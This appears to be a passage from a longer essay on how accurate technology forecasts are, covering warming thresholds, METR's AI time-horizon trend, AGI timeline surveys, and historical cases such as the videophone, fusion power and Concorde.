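In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments pledged to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, measured as an average over decades. Telegraph India's *2025 ranks among three warmest years on record* (2026) reports that European forecasters estimated long-term warming had reached about 1.4 °C by January 2026. They thought it could pass 1.5 °C before 2030, a decade earlier than scientists had predicted in 2015. The crossing had become more certain even though its expected date had moved by ten years. "We are bound to pass it," said Carlo Buontempo, who directs the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service.

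The expected crossing date moved partly because the estimated rate of warming changed. Ten Brinke (2026), in *Global warming less than 1.5°C is already a thing of the past*, describes an analysis that puts warming at 0.18 °C per decade from 1971 to 2010 and 0.40 °C per decade from 2011 to 2025. Starting from 1.4 °C in January 2026, warming would reach 1.5 °C in 2031 at the slower rate and in 2028 at the faster one. It would reach 2 °C in 2059 at the slower rate and in 2041 at the faster one. The difference in rates therefore shifts the 1.5 °C crossing by three years and the 2 °C crossing by 18. The analysis itself extrapolates to a 1.5 °C crossing by 2028, and another study ten Brinke describes gives 2029 for 1.5 °C and 2042 for 2 °C.

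Temperature is also easier to forecast than the lake, because much of its year-to-year variation doesn't accumulate. Down To Earth's *2025 third warmest year on record, as 3-year period breaches 1.5°C threshhold* (2026) gives the Copernicus figures as 1.48 °C for 2023, 1.6 °C for 2024 and 1.47 °C for 2025. El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, contributed to the extra heat of 2024, which was largely gone a year later. When readings scatter around a line like this, the error in its slope shrinks much faster than s/√T. If each year's scatter is about 0.1 °C and independent of the last, 40 years of data give a standard error of roughly 0.014 °C per decade, against a trend of 0.18. Warm years tend to cluster, so the true error is larger, but it is still too small to put the sign of the trend in doubt. The trend also has a known cause, the greenhouse gases that keep building up in the air.

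It is harder to say how much of the recent acceleration will last. Ten Brinke attributes it partly to cleaner air, because governments have been removing particles that cooled the planet, but adds that the exceptional heat of 2024 and 2025 also has an important effect on the estimate. The research group Berkeley Earth calculated that natural variation would have had less than a 1-in-100 chance of producing the heat of 2023 to 2025 if the 1970–2019 trend had continued, according to Hindustan Times' *Global temperatures breach 1.5°C threshold* (2026). That is good evidence that something changed, but three years are too few to establish the new rate.

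The date also depends on the choice of average. The year 2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5 °C, and in November Copernicus called it virtually certain that 2026 would be the second, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. In *We just crossed an ominous global warming threshold*, Bonk (2026) reports that the month before his 2 December article averaged 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. A forecast that warming will "pass 2 °C" could therefore come true in 2026 if it refers to a monthly average, but perhaps not until about 2042 if it refers to the long-term average.

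Long-term warming looks almost certain to cross 1.5 °C, because at the current rate it is only a few years from that level and the cause of the warming persists. Crossing 2 °C is less certain, because the estimated date is about 15 years away and governments could cut emissions and slow the warming before then.

### AI and tasks that take a month

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that it is expected to complete half the time. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is about 7.5 doublings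 in three years.

A time horizon of 16 hours must grow by a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings, to reach a working month of 167 hours. How long that takes depends on the doubling time. METR's first estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months. In January, METR (2026) estimated 131 days for the period since 2023, using an enlarged set of tasks; the old set had given 165 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The dates below assume that the best system had a horizon of exactly 16 hours in May 2026.

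| Doubling time | Wait from 16 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | April 2028 |
| 165 days | 18 months | November 2027 |
| 131 days | 15 months | July 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | June 2027 |

These dates are less than a year apart. That range is probably too narrow for a technology forecast, because it leaves out every source of error except the choice of doubling time.

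One such error is in the starting point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used at that time. A system that solves most of the longest tasks may have a horizon slightly or far beyond them. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, which is larger than the ratio of a working month to 16 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may be real or a statistical artefact.

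*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which at 131 days each would move the crossing about five months earlier or later.

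The trend depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Getting from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The table is based on the assumption that the step from 16 to 167 hours will be no harder than the recent ones.

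The speed has surprised even people close to the data. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40. Less than two months later, after Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts had been much too conservative. She had correctly predicted that the horizon would grow but, by her own account, underestimated the drift.

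The drift may have changed again since then. In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If time horizons sped up in the same proportion, the 15-month wait in the table would shrink to about 8 months.

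Outsiders can't fully check that explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The cause matters for the forecast because growth that depends on ever larger budgets stops when budgets stop growing, while growth from AI improving AI might continue or speed up.

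Growth could also hit a ceiling. METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, but it notes that a curve that levels off looks exponential early on, so small differences in the data would imply very different ceilings. The data therefore don't rule out a ceiling below 167 hours. But the horizon has already doubled seven times since GPT-4, so a ceiling within the next three or four doublings would be something of a coincidence. The forecast that AI will reach a working month on tasks like METR's looks strong.

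The case is weaker for ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, and METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when AI systems had to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

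In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research work to estimate the length of tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He finds that these tasks take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale, at the same success rate, are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and an expert who already knows the work may need only a tenth of the time.

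If real work followed METR's trend from a lower starting point, the gap would delay the crossing by only a few years. Going from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes about 9.3 doublings, which would take 3.3 years at 131 days per doubling or 5.4 years at seven months. Naam raises a more serious objection to the drift, finding that the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the crossing could come much later than these dates. But his comparison covers only a few months, very little data for estimating a drift.

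## When a technology does arrive, how wrong was the predicted date?

People who correctly foresee a technology often get its date wrong. Amara's law, a popular rule named after the forecaster Roy Amara, holds that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If the rule also applied to arrival dates, anyone could improve a forecast by moving the date later.

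The origin of Amara's law is unclear. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates it to 1978, when Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a research group. Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* cites Amara's colleague Paul Saffo, who said Amara first put it into words in the 1960s or 1970s, probably in a forgotten report. In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. He called this a "modern maxim", so he had presumably heard it from someone else. Bill Gates's 1996 version, recorded in WIST (2023), uses two years and ten years.

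Ridley thinks we expect too much of an innovation in its first 10 years and too little over 20, and get it about right at 15. Writers who cite Amara's law disagree about where the short run ends, which makes the law hard to refute. Its defenders can always say that a disappointing technology is still in its short run, and people who quote the law rarely mention technologies that failed for good.

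Amara's law also concerns the effects of existing technologies, not when new ones will arrive. If it applied to arrival dates, most predicted dates would be too early, but Fye and colleagues found that events came before the predicted date about as often as after it.

Since 1995 the consultancy Gartner has drawn a similar idea as a curve called the hype cycle. Expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a trough, and then climb to a plateau where firms use the technology productively. Gartner publishes new charts every year, with an estimate of how long each technology will take to reach the plateau, so researchers can compare old charts with later ones. Steinert and Leifer's *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (2010) and Dedehayir and Steinert's *The Hype Cycle Model* (2016) both did this and found inconsistencies between the model and Gartner's own records.

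In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the hype cycle charts for 2000 to 2016. He counted more than 200 technologies, over 50 of which appeared for only one year. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved from one end of the curve to the other roughly as expected. A technology's position in the trough is therefore little reason to expect that it will soon recover.

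### Four famous forecasts

The table shows four forecasts of technologies that did arrive. The last column divides the error by the length of the forecast.

| Technology | Forecast | Arrival | Error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videophone | About 1970: a million sets in use by 1980 | About 2006, as video calls on home computers | 26 years late | 260% |
| Self-driving car | 2012: ordinary people can try one within five years | 2020, as a taxi service in Phoenix | 3 years late | 60% |
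| Machine that passes for human in a short chat | 1950: in about fifty years | 2025 | 25 years late | 50% |
| Powered flight | 1901: not for fifty years | 1903 | 48 years early | 96% |

All four predictions miss by more than the 30% that Mullins allowed, although she would have marked every one as realised. They show how much the error depends on what counts as arrival, but four famous cases can't show how large such errors usually are.

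AT&T showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970, at $160 a month (well over $1,000 in today's money). Its executives expected a million sets in use by 1980, but the service never had more than a few hundred subscribers. Skype added video to its free internet calls in 2006, and Apple built video calling into the iPhone in 2010. A grader who considers only when customers could first buy a videophone would date its arrival to 1970 and miss the error in AT&T's forecast of how widely it would be used.

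In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, now a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, three years later than he predicted. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla had still not done so by early 2026, six years after Musk's date. At that time Waymo reported about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with a fleet of a few thousand cars.

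Ridley tried to correct for this kind of optimism. Soon after the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, he predicted that in ten years there would be more jobs for drivers than ever and many reports that self-driving cars had disappointed. He thought the cars would suddenly appear everywhere ten years after that, which would be the late 2030s. He may still be right about drivers' jobs, but self-driving cars were carrying paying passengers in six metropolitan areas by 2026, so he may have overcorrected.

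In 1950 Alan Turing forecast that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling it from a person after five minutes of questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, above the 30% Turing's forecast required. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had already fooled 33% of the judges at an event in London. If that counts, Turing's date was 14 years too early, just within Mullins's tolerance.

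Turing thought a computer would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. Home computers passed that level in the 1990s, so he was roughly right about how fast storage would grow. But he badly underestimated how much the task required. Llama 3.1, which interrogators in the same study took for the human 56% of the time, needs about 6 trillion binary digits at its usual precision.

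In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years, or so he recalled in 1908. (The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the figure as a thousand years.) In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take between one million and ten million years, and the brothers flew just over two months later. Few people understood the problem better than Wilbur, but he made his prediction after a summer of disappointing glider trials. In the autumn of 1901 the brothers tested wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and found out why their gliders had produced so little lift.

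### Dating human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. They reduced each one to a single year. In 34 of them, that year was 16 to 25 years after the forecaster wrote. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed, and their predicted waits looked much like those in the others. That comparison is weak, because fifteen is a small sample and predictions with very long waits had not had time to fail.

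Armstrong and Sotala also misread a column of their data and reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, a claim that others often repeat. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they read as "expert" recorded how each forecaster had arrived at the date. Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong divided the forecasters properly, most groups still preferred dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

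Forecasters who always say a technology is twenty years away are not necessarily biased. Suppose human-level AI had a constant hazard rate of 3.5% a year. The median wait would be 20 years in 1960 and still 20 years in 2000, so a forecaster could honestly give the same answer both times. But there would also be a one-in-four chance of arrival within 8 years and a one-in-four chance of a wait longer than 40, so the forecaster should have given a very wide range rather than a single year.

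Surveys avoid the problem of who chooses to publish a prediction. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, has now asked AI researchers four times when machines will outdo people at every task. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest edition, gives the years by which the answers implied a 50% chance:

| Survey | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
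|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The researchers' expected wait shrank by 27 years over eight years. If forecasters use their evidence well, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable, so three revisions in the same direction suggest that the researchers had been reacting too slowly. But there were only three revisions, and each survey reached a different sample. AI Impacts also collected the newest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

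The dates also depend heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked in the latest survey about automating all occupations, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than for all tasks, although a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* shows that the 2023 answers give 2047 for tasks, about 2110 for occupations, and 2073 if an analyst combines the two differently. The choice of question and method therefore affects the date more than all the movement between 2016 and 2024.

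Researchers can even disagree about whether a technology has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of 103 researchers surveyed in October 2026 said artificial general intelligence already exists. The sample is small, but the result suggests that researchers may never agree on which year to measure the old forecasts against.

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, forecasters can change their answers at any time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that the community's predicted date for the first general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded a predicted date of 2031 at the end of 2024. By July 2026 the date had moved later again, to October 2032, according to Metaculus's own list of questions.

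### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score those dates yet, but some shorter-term AI forecasts have been scored. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 resolved questions. Overall, the forecasts were neither too fast nor too slow, but forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The direction of the error depended on what people were forecasting, which nobody could have learned from a general rule like Amara's.

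Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made about a year ahead of AI progress and revenue through the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exact on a research engineering benchmark and a very hard mathematics benchmark. It was too high on a coding benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62% forecast, 82% actual). They expected three leading AI companies to have annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, so we can't use one-year accuracy to decide whose long-range date to trust.

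The best-known miss concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems from two companies did so in July 2025. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030, about ten and five years too late. Their Brier scores on this question were 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. Early in 2022, Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had put it at 8%. Yudkowsky came closest, but he too thought it probably wouldn't happen. People remember this question because the result was so surprising, and one such miss is weak evidence of how well superforecasters predict AI in general.

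*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has had the most public series of corrections. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project described AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027, with an "intelligence explosion" as each system helped to build a better one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median estimate had already slipped to 2028.

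The most likely date for an event is usually earlier than the median date, because a process can be delayed by much more than it can be sped up. The lake that rises by 1 metre a year is most likely to flood the road in about year 6, two years before the median. If a forecaster sets a scenario in the most likely year, readers who treat that year as the central estimate will expect the event too soon.

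AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, following the *Guardian*, reported that the date had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. According to Longterm Wiki, the group objected that newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing its old modal dates with its new medians.

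In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its scenario's pace. At that rate, two years of the scenario's events would take about three years.

The predicted dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project had promised to update "in both directions", as the subtitle of its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes, and in the next update it shortened its timelines slightly. According to the title of the November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the intelligence explosion will probably happen "in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz links the change to METR's report on Anthropic. He puts the chance that an AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and thinks people should have shortened their timelines months earlier.

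In less than two years, the group's expected date moved several years later and then most of the way back. Its members followed the evidence closely and published their revisions, which most forecasters don't do. But anyone who had planned around the group's date would have had to change the plan twice.

### Why the dates go wrong

Many predicted dates are wrong because the forecaster considers one invention and overlooks what else it needs to succeed. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* gives the example of digital music. The MP3 format made songs small enough to send over a network, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them. But there were no suitable licences, payment systems or legal shops, and streaming services took about two more decades to bring them together. The Picturephone had a further difficulty, because a videophone is useless until the people you want to call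 have one too.

Cost can delay the spread of a working technology in the same way. Hardly anyone wanted a Picturephone at $160 a month, while Skype's users already owned a computer and paid almost nothing extra for video. To predict when a technology will be widely used, a forecaster has to estimate what price people will pay as well as what year the device will work.

Regulators and investors can also change when a technology arrives, sometimes in combination. In October 2023, after a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, California suspended the company's permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business 14 months later. Ford had promised a driverless car for ride services by 2021, but in 2022 it and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing the technology for them.

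Such delays can separate the arrival of human-level AI from its effects. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. It then gives a 25% chance that AI will take under 3 more years to actually do half of that work, and a 50% chance that it will take under 10. Personal computers took about 20 years to make a similar transition.

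Another reason, Armstrong and Sotala suggested in 2012, is that some advances need steady work and others need a new idea. Managers can estimate steady work fairly well because they have seen similar projects. Nobody knows how long a missing idea will take, as with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers that Armstrong and Sotala used as their example. In a 2023 survey reported by VentureBeat, AI researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem of that rank. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two years later, a quarter of experts put the chance of it happening by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at only 30%.

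In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof stands, and a result with a human co-author counts, it came about 24 years earlier than the surveyed researchers had expected. When a forecast depends on ideas no one has had yet, the predicted date can therefore be far too late as well as far too early, as Wilbur Wright also found.

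Even when progress is steady, a modest error in its rate can move the date a long way. If a technology has to improve by a factor R and improves by a fraction g each year, the wait is:

T = ln R / ln(1 + g)

A technology that improves 42% a year takes 13 years to improve 100-fold, while one that improves 20% a year takes 25. If a forecaster assumed the faster rate when the slower one was true, the technology would have improved only 11-fold by the predicted date. The error is greater for larger improvements. A 10,000-fold improvement takes 26 years at the faster rate and 51 at the slower one.

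Under the formula, overestimating growth also causes a larger error in the predicted date than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose a forecaster estimates growth of 31% a year, which implies a 17-year wait for the 100-fold improvement. The technology arrives 4 years early if the true rate is 11 percentage points higher, but 8 years late if it is 11 points lower. Forecasters who are equally likely to overestimate or underestimate growth will therefore predict dates that are too early on average, even if they are not overly optimistic.

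Turing's mistake about storage was an error in R. Such an error shifts the date less when the technology is improving quickly, as long as the fast growth continues. If the task needs ten times more improvement than the forecaster thought, the extra wait is about 13 years for a quantity that grows 20% a year, and about 13 months for one that doubles every four months, as METR's time horizons recently have. The AI Futures Project's dates still shifted, because the group kept changing its estimate of the growth rate.

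## Which confidently predicted technologies never arrived?

The videophone, the driverless taxi and the aeroplane all eventually arrived, so they can show how wrong a predicted date was, but not how often a predicted technology never arrives. The table lists five technologies that people confidently predicted but that nobody can use today.

| Technology | Main obstacle | The outcome forecast in 2026 |
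|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Unsolved science and engineering | Unresolved |
| Human hibernation | Unsolved science | Unresolved |
| Supersonic passenger travel | Cost | Came true in 1976, stopped being true in 2003 |
| Flying cars | Cars and airliners did the job more cheaply | Unresolved, and doubtful |
| Digging with nuclear explosives | Public decision | Wrong in practice, though nobody can prove it |

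### Seventy years of fusion forecasts

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of an international conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would be turning fusion into useful electricity by 1975. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that some scientists thought him highly optimistic, but he insisted that he was being conservative. When asked at the next conference how much longer it would take, he replied, "Twenty minus two," according to Modern Power Systems. Because he had kept to his date, it was clear in 1975 that he had been wrong.

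Amasa Bishop, who directed the American fusion programme in the 1950s, thought it reasonable to hope for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two", according to *When fusion was almost there* by ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints part of a 1968 article headed "Power within 30 years".

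The U.S. *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* set a national goal of running a demonstration plant by about 2000. In it, Congress found that a shortage of funds "rather than technical barriers" was slowing progress and that speeding it up would require doubling the budget within seven years. President Carter's *Statement on Signing H.R. 6308* (1980) expressed "considerable confidence" that controlled fusion was achievable. The budget did not double as planned, so supporters can argue that the forecast never got a fair test, although predicting that a technology will arrive includes predicting that someone will pay for it.

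A fusion power plant has to heat its fuel to more than 100 million degrees, produce more energy than it uses, and turn that energy into electricity. Nobody had met all these conditions by spring 2026, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel target, more than its lasers had delivered to the target. But the lasers had drawn about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), so the fusion energy was less than 1% of the electricity used. Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) counts 83 fusion devices that the leading programmes are running, building or planning, and finds that none of those programmes has demonstrated a complete power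 plant.

Forecasts for fusion power now range from 2028 to around mid-century. Helion, a start-up, says it will supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. Type One Energy, which in September received the first American licence for a fusion power plant, aims for 2034, according to WKMS's *Fusion power inches closer as Tennessee issues nation's first license* (2026). Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. He said a commercial reactor was more likely around mid-century, which would be about 75 years after Bhabha's date.

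An old joke holds that fusion is always 30 years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy*, tested it by collecting 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that mention a waiting time. They fitted a curve to the waits for a first plant that feeds the grid. Adding each wait to its year gives the date that scientists were, in effect, predicting:

| Year | Wait on the fitted curve | Implied date |
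|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Over twenty years, the predicted date moved more than twenty years later, and then it stopped moving. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is out of date. The last row of the table supports them, but the data are thin. Only one of the pre-2000 publications they studied estimates the wait for a first plant, so the 1992 figure is close to a guess. A straight line fitted to the same data shows no statistically significant trend. When an author merely repeated the joke, the team recorded the joke's number as that author's own estimate.

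### Four other cases

Supersonic airliners arrived, but in far smaller numbers than predicted. In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration expected a market for about 500 by 1990. Boeing put the cockpit of its 747 above the main deck partly so that airlines could load freight through the nose once supersonic aircraft had taken the passengers. Concorde, the British and French airliner, began commercial flights in January 1976, but only 14 ever flew for airlines. It burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 carrying about four times as many passengers, and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land. British Airways and Air France retired it in 2003. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since, although an American start-up, Boom, flew a small supersonic test aircraft in 2025 and hopes to build an airliner.

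Concorde counts permanently as a success on the curve F(t), because the curve can never fall. But people in the 1960s expected supersonic travel to become and remain normal. A grader who checks only whether a technology arrived will give full marks to a forecast of one that its users later abandoned.

Henry Ford predicted in 1940 that a combination of aeroplane and motor car was coming, even if people smiled at the idea, but he gave no date. In 1949 the American engineer Moulton Taylor flew his Aerocar, a car with detachable wings, and in 1956 the US authorities certified it. Taylor needed about 500 orders to start mass production, got roughly half that number, and built six. An owner needed a pilot's licence, a runway and good weather. For most journeys, driving or taking an airliner was cheaper and easier.

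Ford was right that someone could build the machine, but wrong if he meant that many people would want it. Several companies now sell or develop small electric aircraft, and Chinese regulators certified a pilotless two-seater in 2023. The two-seater cannot drive on a road, so it might count as Ford's combination only under a generous reading of his prediction.

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives, so by Muehlhauser's reading they gave each a better than 83% chance of arriving by 2000.

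The United States was already testing nuclear digging under Project Plowshare, which its Atomic Energy Commission had started in 1957 to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, told Alaskans that his laboratory could dig them a harbour in the shape of a polar bear. In 1962 a test in Nevada made a crater nearly 400 metres wide, which showed that the method worked, but it also spread fallout over several states. Local people and scientists opposed the Alaskan harbour, and the government shelved it. The test ban treaty of 1963 then prohibited explosions that carry radioactive debris across a border, which made a nuclear-dug canal through Central America very hard to arrange. The government ended Plowshare in 1977. A future government could revive it, so the forecast that nuclear digging will happen is technically still open,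 but it would be unreasonable to keep treating it as merely delayed.

Nobody knows how to make a person hibernate. Doctors can cool a patient by a few degrees for a day after a cardiac arrest, but they need drugs to stop the body from fighting the cold, whereas a hibernating animal lowers its own metabolism. In 2020 Japanese researchers put mice and rats into a similar state by activating a specific group of brain cells. Rats do not normally hibernate, so this gives some reason to think that other mammals could enter such a state too. It is still unknown whether people could hibernate safely for months.

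These cases help explain why well-informed people can be too confident. A new technology has to succeed at every step, whereas any one of several causes could bring down the bridge. Suppose a device has a 90% chance of working, an 80% chance of becoming affordable if it works, an 80% chance of then beating its rivals, and a 90% chance of getting permission after all that. Its chance of coming into wide use is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 52%. A physicist may be right about the first number and have little idea of the others. Fusion faces the same problem even if the science works out, because its rivals keep getting cheaper. Solar panels cost $6 per watt in 2000 and 12 cents today, according to TechSpot.

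### Why "not yet" looks like "never"

Years of waiting should lower a forecaster's confidence that a technology will ever arrive, as they did for the two curves that ended at 0.95. If the starting probability is p, and the wait for a technology that does arrive follows an exponential distribution with a mean of d years (a constant hazard rate of 1/d), the chance left after t years is:

p·exp(−t/d) / (p·exp(−t/d) + 1 − p)

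The numerator is the probability that the technology will arrive but has not done so by year t. The denominator adds the probability that it never will. Up to year t, people waiting for a late technology and people waiting for an impossible one have the same evidence, since neither technology has arrived. A long wait can still make "never" more likely, because a long delay is unusual if the technology is coming and certain if it is not.

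With p = 0.9, d = 20 and t = 60, the chance falls to about 31%. The table also shows a forecaster who thinks d is equally likely to be 5 or 35 years.

| Years without it | d = 20 | d = 5 or 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 77% | 72% |
| 40 | 55% | 59% |
| 60 | 31% | 45% |
| 80 | 14% | 31% |

Both forecasters begin with an average wait of 20 years. The unsure one loses confidence faster at first, because the technology fails to appear in the early years, when it probably would have if the mean wait were 5 years. By year 60 she has almost ruled out the 5-year mean, so she now expects to wait another 35 years if the technology is coming at all. Her expected wait has grown without any dishonesty. Her confidence has fallen from 90% to 45%, which is a smaller fall than she would have had with d fixed at 20.

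In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) describes this kind of lengthening wait from his own 60 years around fusion research. He writes that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20 years old. Suppose that this is the right way to estimate the date, so that fusion, if it is coming, always has an even chance of arriving within as many years as research has already lasted. The odds that it will ever arrive should then halve each time the age of the research doubles. Someone who put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour when research was 10 years old should put them at 4.5 to 1 at 20 years, 2.25 to 1 at 40 and about 1.1 to 1 at 80, which is a probability of 53%.

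A forecaster can avoid this fall by changing d afterwards. If he decides in year 60 that the mean wait was 600 years all along, the formula still gives an 89% chance that the technology will eventually arrive. But he must then also accept that it has only about a 3% chance of arriving in the next 20 years. Forecasters who keep lengthening d seldom accept this. Instead, they leave p where it was and announce a new date that is again quite near. Luu gives the example of Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than his original deadline.

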